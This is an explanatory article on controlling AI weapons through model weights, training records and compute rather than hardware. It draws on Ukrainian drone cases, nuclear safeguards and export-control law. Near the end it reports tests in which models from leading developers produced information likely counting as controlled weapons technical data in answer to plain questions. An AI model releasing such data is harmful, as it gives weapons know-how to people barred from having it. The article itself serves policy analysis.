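# Controlling AI weapons through model weights and training records instead of hardware

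## What does it mean to regulate the model instead of the weapon?

Arms control is when states agree to limit the weapons they develop, build, own or use. For most of its history, it has dealt with physical things such as warships, missiles, land mines, poison gas, and the uranium and plutonium inside nuclear bombs. Some newer laws and proposals target the digital parts of artificial intelligence (AI) systems: the trained model, the computing power used to train it, and the record of how its developer made it. Most of the difficulties of controlling a trained model, and a few of the attractions, come from the fact that it is a file.

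### The parts of an armed drone

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Ukraine counts them as the first civilians killed by a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The New York Times*. Operators set the drone's course, and its own software chose the target. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reported that investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the American company Nvidia, in the wreckage, and that the object-recognition software on it was unencrypted and still readable.

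A weapon like this has six parts, and a different kind of rule fits each. The airframe determines range and payload. As an example of a rule for this part, Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, give the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that limits exports of certain classes of missiles. The ban on cluster munitions applies to the munition. Sensors (here a camera) and the processor usually come under export controls, which require a licence before listed goods, software or technology pass to foreign countries or persons. Cheap civilian parts easily get past these controls. Nvidia does not sell its Jetson Orin module in Russia, but Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, noted that resale markets supply it. Nvidia describes the module as a low-cost product for civilian robotics and machine vision, as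 reported in Izvestia Ukraine's *Американські мікрокомп'ютери Nvidia виявлено в уламках збитих російських дронів* (2026).

The fifth part is the model, the file the drone uses to identify objects such as trucks in camera images. The sixth is the training data, the images from which the model learned, which are not carried on the drone. Training data can be valuable in its own right. Hale (2026) reported in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that Enabled Intelligence would train drone models on 500,000 hours of video from the war, or about 57 years of continuous footage. Rules about models and training data are newer than rules about the other parts, and the rest of the subject depends on them.

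These last parts can also be moved between weapons. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) study that draws on dozens of interviews, found that Ukrainian firms sell a chip with software on it, sometimes with a camera, as a separate module. The module fits small drones, long-range strike drones and gun turrets on ground vehicles. Much of the military value comes from the module. CSIS put the share of drone attacks that reach their target at 10 to 20 percent under manual control and 70 to 80 percent with autonomous navigation. But a drone with the software may look the same from outside as one without it, which is the first reason Lamberth and Scharre expect compliance with any rule on military AI to be hard to check.

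### How training makes a model

A model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights. At the outset the weights are random and the output is worthless. Training software shows the model an example, say a video frame in which a person has marked a truck, and measures how far the model's answer falls from the marked one. It then works out for each weight whether raising or lowering it would shrink the error, and moves the weight a little:

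new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

The software repeats this over all the examples, often many times. When the developer stops training, the software saves the weights to a file. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. The footage is stored separately, and deleting it afterwards doesn't change the model.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For language models, engineers commonly estimate it as 6 × the number of weights × the number of word fragments in the training text. The 6 comes from the operations per weight for each fragment, about two to produce an answer and four to work out the corrections. A model with 100 billion weights that learns from 17 trillion fragments therefore takes roughly 10^25 FLOP to train. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*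 (Ansari, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training compute is above 10^25 FLOP, a legal cutoff known as a compute threshold.

Running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes training clusters with tens of thousands of specialised AI chips, and estimates that running one copy of a trained model takes perhaps a few dozen. An onboard model, one small enough to run inside a drone or missile, needs a single cheap processor. So a state that controls large stocks of chips has the most control over a model during training and much less afterwards.

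The two common ways to get a new model without paying for all of its training are fine-tuning and distillation. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model's weights on new examples, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Ukrainian developers have done this with publicly available models and combat footage, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The developer puts many questions to the existing model and trains the new one on the answers, without needing the existing model's weights. The new model acquires abilities from the existing one, though rarely all of them.

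Both methods derive new models from earlier ones. A model's training provenance is the record of how much compute its training took, what data went in and which earlier models it came from. Data lineage is the part of that record that covers where the data originated and how the developer processed them. The provenance of a Ukrainian targeting model might show that it began as an open-source image model and was then trained briefly, on ordinary chips, with a few thousand labelled frames from the front. Somebody has to keep this record, because it is not visible in the weights.

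Who can do any of this depends partly on whether a model is open-weight or closed-weight. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The weights of a closed-weight model stay on the servers of its developer or customers, and other people can only send the model requests.

### Two things that people call AI weapons

The AI weapon in the Zaporizhzhia case was a drone that carried a bomb and a narrow AI model. Without the model, a human pilot could still have steered the drone and its bomb. A rule about the model would change how well such a weapon works and how much it depends on a pilot. Regulators could still make rules about the airframe, the explosive and the chip as well.

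The phrase also covers general-purpose models whose abilities resemble a weapon's. Lamberth and Scharre point out that large models acquire skills relevant to cyber, chemical or biological attacks as part of their general competence, though nobody designed them as weapons. The same weights can help a programmer repair a software fault or help an intruder find one. These models involve no airframe or munition that another rule could cover, only the weights file and the computers that run it.

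Some systems fall between the two. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes partnerships between defence contractors and AI companies to build military tools on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). Whether regulators should treat such a tool like a drone or like a chatbot depends on whether they want to prevent bad targeting decisions or the spread of the underlying model to other users.

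### What an arms control rule needs

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), sorts historical cases of arms control by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply. Some deny states access to the underlying technology, some ban development or production, some cap the number of weapons, and some restrict their use in war. At any stage, a working rule defines what it covers, sets a limit, and includes a way to check compliance and a response to breaches.

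A rule can fail if it poorly defines what it regulates. Before the First World War, states banned poison gas released from projectiles, but Lamberth and Scharre note that this wording technically allowed Germany to release chlorine from canisters at the Second Battle of Ypres. They see a similar problem with "AI", a term so loosely defined that a ban on military AI would resemble a nineteenth-century ban on industrialisation.

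Missile treaties show how negotiators pair limits with ways to check them. New START, which expired in February 2026, capped American and Russian nuclear warheads. The earlier Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty eliminated a class of missiles. Fujimoto and Benz recount that the banned Soviet SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Negotiators have also chosen what to limit based on what they could check. Several Cold War treaties limited missiles of a given type whatever they carried, since a missile is easier to see than the warhead inside it.

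The main deterrent to a breach is the prospect of the other side doing the same. Before they ratified the 1925 protocol against gas, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would no longer bind them if any country broke it.

The most developed system of checks concerns fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that their civilian material stays in civilian use. The agency's safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235, which makes up at least 20 percent of such uranium. Inspectors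 use these figures to determine how large a loss they must be able to notice, not how much a state may keep for itself. To help decide how often to inspect, the agency also estimates how long a diverter would need to turn material into bomb parts. The estimates range from 7–10 days for plutonium metal to 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium.

The method is material accountancy, the practice of measuring and balancing quantities of fissile material to detect diversion. Operators divide a plant into areas, measure what enters and leaves each one, take stock periodically and calculate the "material unaccounted for":

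unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 38 kg and then finds 101.6 kg in stock. Its records imply 102 kg, so 0.4 kg is missing. If the typical measurement error over the period is 0.3 kg, error could plausibly explain that gap, but not a gap of 8 kg. The IAEA verifies the figures independently, and its Board of Governors can act on a breach.

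### Fissile material, chips, weights and data compared

Writers on AI most often compare its control to nuclear control. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use this comparison and argued that the differences are often as instructive as the similarities, because it is useful to learn why a nuclear method would fail for AI. The table compares fissile material with three ingredients of AI on the physical properties that control of fissile material depends on.

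| | Fissile material | AI chips | Model weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight, with some measurement error | Yes, one by one | They can measure a file, but not count hidden copies | They can measure a collection, but not count hidden copies |
| Can outsiders detect it at a distance? | Sometimes, by its radiation | Not single chips; large data centres usually | No | No |
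| Can a holder copy it? | No | No; more chips need a factory | Yes, at almost no cost | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Does use consume it? | Yes, in a reactor or a bomb | No, though chips age | No | No |
| Can an authority take it back? | Yes, if it finds the material | Yes, if it finds the chips | Not once copies have spread | Not once copies have spread |

Numerical limits suit things that come in countable units, such as chips. Inspectors can check a data centre's chips against their unique identifiers, a measure listed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A limit on the number of copies of a model would achieve little, because anyone with one copy can make more. A single complete file of weights is the equivalent of a significant quantity of nuclear material. A limit on models therefore has to be based on something other than number, such as the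 compute used to train the model, its abilities, its origin or who may hold it.

Detection differs just as much. Border equipment can detect fissile material because it is radioactive, but Ansari observes that chips emit no such signal. A large cluster of chips draws tens of megawatts and fills a building that satellites can see, but the building reveals little about the work inside. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can measure whether the uranium is fit for a power station or a bomb, whereas inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace that separates a permitted computation from a prohibited one, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). A military could also load different software into its drones the day after an inspection. Evidence about models therefore has to come from records, or from monitoring that continues while the machines run.

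Nuclear controls are hard to apply to model weights, mainly because weights can be copied. Material accountancy detects diverted plutonium because it is missing from the plant. Copying a weights file leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. A control on weights must therefore prevent the first unauthorised copy, which requires much tighter security than keeping chips from leaving a building.

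Nuclear secrets leaked too, when Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs. But anyone who stole a bomb design still needed plutonium, whereas someone who steals model weights needs only processors to run them. A large model takes a few dozen data-centre chips, and an onboard model takes something like the Jetson, bought on the resale market.

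Using model weights does not consume them, so cutting off supply does not affect those who already have a copy. The IAEA can end its safeguards on nuclear material that a reactor has consumed or that has become practicably irrecoverable. Weights never reach that point, though they can lose their value. Targeting models become outdated as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys, and CSIS found that they need continual updates from the battlefield. The makers of such weapons therefore need fresh data regularly, although any one batch of footage is as easy to copy as the model.

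The last row of the table matters for responding to breaches. A state caught with undeclared plutonium can hand it over, but after the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto the message board 4chan in 2023, there was no object to hand over and no way to know who had kept a copy. The developer of a closed-weight model can cut off a customer who misuses it, but only while the weights remain on servers the developer controls.

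## Why do some proposals move control from hardware to models?

In July 2026 Ukrainian forces began receiving 50,000 Shrikes, small strike drones that a pilot normally flies by watching video from an onboard camera. Each of the new Shrikes carries an extra module, a small computer with guidance software. The operator marks a target in the camera image, and the drone locks on and flies into it without further piloting, as Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*. Auterion (2026), the company that makes the module, also promises swarming, in which drones coordinate, through a later software update, with no new hardware. An inspector who took a Shrike apart before and after that update would find the same parts. Some proposals would control models instead of hardware because of weapons like this one.

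### One airframe, several weapons

The same airframe can be a remotely piloted or partly autonomous weapon, and the conversion is cheap. Auterion expects $100 million from an order for 50,000 drones, or about $2,000 a drone, and had already sent Ukraine about 40,000 units, according to Breaking Defense's *Auterion, Ukrainian drone-maker Skyfall to supply 50,000 FPVs* (2026). McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, wrote that both armies have added autonomous functions to drones they already had, but that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield.

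Once a drone has a suitable computer on board, its software determines how much is left for the pilot to do. In an American test in February 2026, the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed combat aircraft, switched from one company's autonomy software to another's without landing, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reported. An update can't do much for a drone that has no processor to run it, so a regulator might try to control the processor instead of the software.

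Hardware is difficult to control because the processor is an ordinary product. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian drones with autonomous guidance, including some that can find, select and strike a target without an operator, run on parts such as the Raspberry Pi 4. The Raspberry Pi 4 is a single-board computer popular with schools and hobbyists, and it costs about $100.

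A hardware rule aimed at AI weapons would therefore miss drones built from civilian parts if it listed only military ones, and would cover classroom computers and factory robots if it listed civilian parts too. A cap on airframes would be just as crude. CSIS found that Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions in 2024, when the country built nearly 2 million drones, so a cap that year would have covered about 200 airframes for every one with AI.

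Lamberth and Scharre suggest getting around this problem by banning all armed small drones, whatever software they run. The ban would not cover hobby drones, because they carry no warhead. But armies would have to give up a weapon they use by the million, and Lamberth and Scharre find that states seldom give up weapons they value. Hardware rules are therefore possible here, but only if they also cover armed drones that don't use AI.

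The argument is much weaker for general-purpose models, because training one at the frontier takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which a government can count and license. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that open weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", so governments should shift control towards the hardware, the opposite of what the drones suggest. Hardware controls work worst against drones, whose models are small and easy to make, and best against frontier models, whose few developers would also be the easiest to supervise directly.

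### What a rule about models could gain

Supporters of model-level rules hope first for precision. A rule could forbid software that picks out people as targets but allow software that keeps a drone on course when jamming cuts its radio link. Training data sometimes makes a model's purpose clear. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers, which has no obvious civilian use. A model that recognises trucks or people is harder to classify because carmakers and rescue services want the same ability.

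Most of this precision disappears with general-purpose models. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) points out that the same model can write a legal brief, draft fraudulent emails and help design a protein. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) adds that the threat depends "far less on the model itself than on its user", the information the model can reach and the decisions it may influence. If so, a precise rule would have to govern access and use, which is practical only for closed-weight models.

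Shaw and colleagues still want restraint to begin with the developers, because much less is left to decide after a company has released a model or military planners and biologists have built it into their work. In April 2026 their institute, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, brought more than 100 people from AI companies, governments, universities and American national laboratories to California to discuss limits on AI in nuclear and biological matters. Several leading AI companies have endorsed continuing the process.

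Frontier models allow time to act early. A large training run needs chips, power and coordination, and it can leave evidence before the model is finished, as Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative*. States have acted early in the past, as when they banned blinding lasers before armies depended on them. Lamberth and Scharre think weapons may be easier to ban at that stage.

Onboard models leave almost no such interval. Ukrainian firms train them on small datasets and retrain them as the enemy adapts. Ivan Luzghin, a Ukrainian analyst cited by Kryzhanivska, thinks Russia's daytime strikes on Kyiv in December 2026 served partly to calibrate the AI guidance of its jet-powered drones. If so, the developers were still adjusting the system while Russia was using it against a city. A rule that applied before deployment would have come too late for the existing drones and would have had to be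 in force before the next retraining.

Another claimed advantage of controlling models is that it could cover weapons that need no special hardware. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's onboard models have millions of weights, roughly a thousandth as many as the smallest large language models, and run on Jetson Orins with about a fourteenth of the power of an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. Rules based on frontier chips or training compute therefore miss these systems. A rule about models could legally cover them on any device, but it would be hard to enforce because a drone workshop's training run looks like any other use of an office computer.

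Moving control from hardware to models has a real advantage for general-purpose models, provided the weights are closed. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, for 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. About four of the intrusions succeeded, according to Dodge and Hochberg. The attackers worked through American infrastructure, so a ban on shipping chips to China would not have stopped them. Anthropic could cut off their access, which nobody could have done if they had downloaded an open-weight model and run it themselves.

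Finally, there may be few developers to supervise. Lamberth and Scharre observe that the cost of training concentrates frontier work in a handful of rich companies. But the concentration doesn't last long for any one ability. Open-source equivalents appeared 14 months after GPT-3, an early large language model, and 15 months after DALL·E, an image generator. Gupta and Reddie warn that if regulators rely on a few companies for evidence, those companies gain influence over which risks count and which tests are thought feasible.

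Drone software has many more makers, because developers can start from free vision models, but a few suppliers of modules may account for much of what reaches the front. Auterion's deliveries and orders for Ukraine total about 90,000 units. A regulator could easily find the company, but its business is supplying allied governments with the ability that the rule would restrict.

### Which digital part to control

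People who want to regulate the digital side of AI weapons disagree about which part to regulate. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, make the broadest proposal. Present commitments on AI mostly leave each party to check itself, but Fujimoto and Benz want states to inspect one another's military AI systems for prohibited abilities. Agreements would set out which weights, code, training data and logs inspectors may see, and would protect the rest. No accepted definition of the prohibited abilities exists, so Fujimoto and Benz would keep humans in charge of these systems until there is one.

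Fujimoto and Benz also propose limiting training compute, but only for military AI. Compute limits on all frontier models are contentious, partly because they affect innovation and who holds power in the industry. Fujimoto and Benz hypothesise that compute is more closely related to particular risks in military AI than in AI generally, and they call for experiments on how it affects autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. The small models in Ukrainian drones are evidence against the hypothesis for that class of weapon. It is more plausible for systems that advise commanders, which contractors are likely to build on frontier models. But a civilian developer would then have used most of the compute before any army was involved, so a limit on military projects alone would not cover it.

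Fujimoto and Benz raise a serious objection to their own plan. The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons, still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. They blame the mix of governments and private companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills and the fact that most biological research has peaceful uses. They expect software to be even harder to verify. They answer that the difficulty makes the risks more urgent, which is a reason to do the research but doesn't show that inspection would work.

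In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) propose focusing controls on data. They argue that AI systems contain no hardware or software distinctive enough to restrict without also restricting ordinary computing. Today's models combine familiar components with neural networks that date back to work from the 1960s to the 1980s. In the authors' view, an AI system is distinguished by what it has learned, so controls should apply to the data developers use to train it.

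Khlaaf and colleagues are concerned about intelligence, surveillance and targeting, which they think policymakers have neglected in favour of hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Commercial models learn from personal information that developers collect from the web or buy from data brokers. An army or a foreign adversary could use such a model to identify and track people. The researchers therefore propose removing personal data from the training sets of commercial models, and extending restrictions on the flow of personal data to models trained on it. For military AI, they want a traceability mandate, which would require a documented record of how developers and data workers made the system. Armies may also need models built entirely separately from commercial ones.

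Proponents of these proposals have little confidence in keeping weights secret, because outsiders can recover some training data, or train an imitation, by sending a model requests. This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes that closing a model prevents data leaks and copying.

The proposal on personal data would block only one way of building a targeting system. Its main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that Israel's military has used in Gaza and that rely on personal data. As Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge, none of them is a foundation model, their term for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, so removing personal data from commercial training sets would not have prevented them. It also would not affect a drone trained to recognise trucks, because pictures of trucks are not personal data. Traceability would apply to both the systems used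 in Gaza and the drone, if the army using them accepted it.

Lamberth and Scharre prefer limits on things that outsiders can see and a software update can't change, such as a weapon's physical features or, for the largest models, computing infrastructure. But they also say that export controls on chips may need matching controls on models above a compute threshold, because a trained model needs little compute to run.

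Gupta and Reddie propose starting from the harm an AI system can do. They define AI weaponisation as deliberately using an AI system to do physical, digital or psychological harm, or to gain a one-sided edge in a conflict. They also include systems that could already do either, whatever the developer intended, and systems that give substantial help. This definition covers both drones and general-purpose models that find software vulnerabilities, without referring to compute. Regulators would measure these abilities with regularly updated tests. The drawback is that the definition is broad. Good logistics software can also create an advantage in conflict, but few people would call it a weapon.

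### The objection that nobody can cap a general-purpose technology

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, reject the whole approach. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. They argue that AI is a general-purpose capability, and that countries compete over its inputs, such as chips, chip factories, skilled people and electricity. When a user switches a model from legal work to fraud, there is "no inspectable change in inventory". They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section making this case, working from a conversation with one of them.

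They also argue that China favours a treaty because it expects to cheat while Americans comply, and because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down.

Lamberth and Scharre give the best reply to the charge of a category error. They agree that AI is a general-purpose technology and that a ban on all military AI is unworkable. But the internal combustion engine and industrial chemistry were general-purpose technologies too, and states still made rules about submarines, aircraft, exploding bullets and poison gas. Many of those rules failed, but not because the weapons were hard to define. Maritime law, for example, required submarines to surface, give warning and take a merchant crew aboard before sinking the ship. Germany tried to comply at first in the First World War, but the rule failed because a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship.

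The ban on blinding lasers shows how states can regulate one application of a technology. It prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but doesn't limit laser power or restrict lasers in general, and states have so far observed it. A similar rule could prohibit drones designed to select human targets without an operator, and it wouldn't require anyone to count models.

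This reply works well for a weapon that carries a model, but less well for a general-purpose model, because nobody designs a separate version for attack. Dodge and Hochberg are right that a cap makes little sense for general-purpose models.

But caps are only one kind of control, and Dodge and Hochberg themselves call for strict export controls to keep chips, cloud access, software and expertise from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Denying rivals a technology is one of the oldest forms of arms control, and their proposal would apply it to AI despite AI's many civilian uses. They object mostly to agreements between rivals. They also concede that some restricted technology gets past current export controls. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through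 cloud services.

Daley proposes that the United States and China each declare training runs above a set amount of compute in advance and accept some monitoring of them, with no cap on what anyone may build. Both could keep developing with less risk of surprise. Monitoring would have to detect a prohibited run during training, because finding it after someone has copied the finished model gives no warning. The bargain also depends on neither side expecting a small, temporary lead to become permanent. A country that expected its lead to be decisive would have little reason to join, and Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to secure a decisive lead as fast as it can.

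## What does existing law say about controlling files?

Export controls already cover files. A company needs a licence to email the design of a missile part to a foreign buyer, just as it would to ship the part. Governments can therefore restrict some AI models without a new treaty. But officials wrote these rules for blueprints and ordinary programs, and how they apply to a trained model is often unclear.

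The most widely used export control lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that includes the United States, Russia and most of Europe, but not China. Its members agree on which goods, software and technology their own laws should cover, with one list for military items and another for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The arrangement has no legal force, so each state writes the entries into national law, as the UK government does in its *UK Export Control List* (2025). *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that in the United States, the State Department licenses weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and the Commerce Department licenses dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations.

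### How the lists treat algorithms, data and models

In a 2026 paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Kolja Brockmann examined when export controls apply to AI. Export controls can cover algorithms, training data and trained models as "software" or "technology", and each category has its own test.

Software needs a licence if a list describes it specifically, or if someone "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a listed item. Brockmann notes that some states interpret this phrase more strictly than others.

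"Technology" means specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, such as blueprints, formulae, tables and manuals. It needs a licence only if it is "required" for a listed item. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022) defines "required" technology as the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". An aerodynamics textbook helps an engineer design a missile, but it doesn't need a licence because it isn't peculiarly responsible for the missile's range.

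A file of weights doesn't fit neatly into either category, software or technology. The lists define software as a collection of programs, whereas weights are numbers that a program reads, so they look more like technology. The lists' examples of technical data include "models", alongside blueprints and diagrams, though the word may not refer to neural networks there. When the United States briefly put the weights of the most advanced closed models on its dual-use list in 2025, it gave them the number 4E091, in which the E stands for technology (*Sovereign by necessity*, 2026).

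The control lists generally exempt basic scientific research and anything "in the public domain", meaning that its owner has made it available without restrictions on passing it on. Chinese law also has a public-domain exemption. An open-weight model is therefore usually outside the lists, however useful it is to an army. The munitions list states the exemption under ML22, its entry for technology, but has no matching note under ML21, its entry for software, so whether a published military model is exempt could depend on which entry a national authority applies.

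Catch-all controls can require a licence for unlisted software and technology destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. Russia, which has a veto in the Security Council, is under no such embargo, so restrictions on supplying its army come from national and European Union sanctions.

National catch-all controls can reach further. They can cover any model, but only if the exporter knows or suspects something about the customer. Americans may need a licence if they knowingly help to train AI models for companies headquartered in China, under a policy statement from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Azman's *Owning the Code, Losing Control* finds that an exporter in Britain may need a licence for a model after learning or suspecting that its outputs could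 support a programme for weapons of mass destruction.

### One detector, before and after fine-tuning

Suppose a company has three files. The first is a generic object detector, a model that draws boxes around cars, people and animals in a video frame. The second is the same detector fine-tuned on several thousand labelled images of armoured vehicles. The third is that set of images.

The generic detector is almost certainly outside the lists. The public-domain exemption applies if its weights are public, and even if the company has kept them private, they are not specially designed for a listed item. Brockmann thinks basic machine-learning algorithms have so many other uses that they would usually fail the "required" test too, even where the finished model built with them needs a licence. The company would need a licence only under a catch-all, for instance if it knew the buyer was a missile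 programme in North Korea.

The fine-tuned detector probably needs a licence if the company made it for a weapon. Guidance equipment specially designed for military use is on the munitions list, and ML21.a covers software specially designed or modified for the development, production, operation or maintenance of listed equipment. A detector adapted to a military guidance module fits that description.

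The buyer might instead plan to run the detector on a hobbyist's computer in a civilian drone, neither of which is on the list. ML21.c fills this gap by covering software specially designed or modified to let unlisted equipment perform the military functions of listed equipment. This is the clearest case in which existing law already does what supporters of model-level rules want, because a Raspberry Pi that is uncontrolled in a classroom needs a licence, in principle, once such software is on it.

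Whether ML21.c covers a model still depends on why the company made it. A company that built a detector for armoured vehicles could say it was for researchers who count destroyed tanks in news photographs. The training record helps settle such disputes. Brockmann observes that raw data show little about a developer's purpose, but that each round of selecting and labelling makes the purpose clearer. Many arms producers collect and label their own data or commission a private dataset, which makes it easier to show that the resulting model was specially designed.

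The labelled images are the hardest of the three to classify. Although a photograph of a tank at a parade is public, a private collection of 5,000 such photographs with a box drawn around each tank is not. The collection might still fail the "required" test, since another collection would train the detector about as well. The case for control is much stronger if the images come from a military thermal camera and the labels mark where the armour is thinnest. American law takes a similar approach. The ITAR definition of technical data, as set out in Stanford's *Export Controls Decision Tree*, includes photographs required to design, produce or operate a weapon. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* adds that a dataset's classification depends on the information in it, whatever the file type.

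Another entry, ML17.f, might also apply. It covers "libraries" specially designed for military use with listed equipment. A library is a collection of technical information that equipment can refer to in order to perform better, such as an electronic catalogue of enemy radar signals. A detector doesn't look anything up in its training images once it is running, so the images fit this definition badly. The weights may fit it better, though the drafters probably didn't have them in mind.

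The same tests are much less effective at controlling general-purpose models. ML21.b.5 covers software specially designed or modified for military offensive cyber operations. A model that finds software vulnerabilities because it is good at programming generally was not specially designed for that purpose, so the entry does not cover it, even if it finds them better than anything an army has built. The entry would cover a version that an army had fine-tuned for attacks.

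In January 2020 the US Commerce Department added a more specific entry to its export controls. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes New 0Y521 Control on Certain Machine Learning* (2020) reports that it covers software specially designed to train a neural network to analyse satellite and other geospatial imagery automatically. An analyst would use such software to build a detector, and a file of finished weights would not meet the entry's terms by itself. The entry was temporary, and the department renewed it for two further years, the longest it could without a special finding by a senior official, according to Export Compliance Daily (2022). Cremean describes the existing American controls on AI software as narrow and aimed at niche, closed-weight systems.

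Brockmann would like states to publish guidance on the two tests, specify which uses of AI should trigger control (fully autonomous weapons, for example), and perhaps add list entries for sensitive systems such as facial recognition. Guidance is easier because a government can issue it alone, whereas a new Wassenaar entry needs the agreement of every member, including Russia.

Even a clear rule is hard to enforce when it applies to files. Wassenaar members agree that their controls should cover transfers by any means, including electronic ones. But customs officers don't see uploads, so authorities depend on audits and digital forensics to find violations. Brockmann also warns that some researchers and companies may not realise they are exporters.

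### Models trained on controlled defence data

Defence companies also train models on controlled material, such as aircraft maintenance manuals or simulations of a missile's flight. The law on the data is fairly settled. Controlled information stays controlled when it becomes training data, and under ML22 this applies even if the information is also useful for civilian products. In the United States, showing such information to a foreign engineer inside the country counts as a "deemed export". Friling Law gives the example of granting the engineer access to a code repository.

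A model built for a weapon is also a fairly easy case, because the law controls it based on what it does, regardless of its training data.

It is much less clear whether controls on training data carry over to the weights of a model that is not built for a weapon. An example is a chatbot that answers mechanics' questions and was trained mostly on public text and partly on the controlled manuals of a fighter aircraft. Friling Law says only that weights may be under control "if they reflect controlled system characteristics or operational capabilities". Lexpert's *The anatomy of AI export-controlled projects* describes a risk where users could get the model to repeat the controlled information or combine it with something else.

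Copyright lawyers have a similar problem classifying weights. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) describes two possibilities. Weights might be a compressed copy of the training data, like a zip file, in which case the rights in the data would extend to the weights, or they might be a new work derived from the data. The answer may differ between training examples, because a model compresses some more than others.

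The comparison with copyright is only partly useful, because copyright protects authors, whereas export control is meant to keep information and abilities from an adversary. For the mechanics' chatbot, the sensible question is whether a user could extract the manuals' contents. A developer can test this by trying to extract them, although a failed attempt doesn't prove that a more skilled user would fail.

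Testing for leaked text would miss another way that training data can carry over into a model. For example, a model could learn to identify aircraft from classified radar recordings. It might be impossible to reconstruct any of the recordings from the model's weights, but anyone who held the weights could identify the aircraft, which is what the recordings were for. The "required" test handles this case better because it depends on what the information achieves.

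Existing rules on mixed products don't help much. Under what ITAR lawyers call the "see-through rule", a listed component stays controlled inside a larger product. The dual-use regulations are more lenient. Khlaaf and colleagues note that foreign-made items can come under them if 25 percent or more of their content is controlled and of US origin. That share can be calculated for a machine with a parts list, but there is no obvious way to calculate how much of a model's value came from 300 pages of manuals.

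### Models that produce controlled information

A model can also produce controlled information even if it wasn't trained on any. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers with help from an expert who had classified items for the State Department. Each model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category of weapon, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. The testers asked plain questions and didn't try to bypass any safeguards. They didn't build anything, so they could not confirm that the answers would work.

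The legal definitions depend on what information is for, whether an engineer or a model wrote it. This weakens the idea that the origin of a model's training data could settle the model's legal status. A developer might show that the training data contained no controlled documents and still have a model that writes them.

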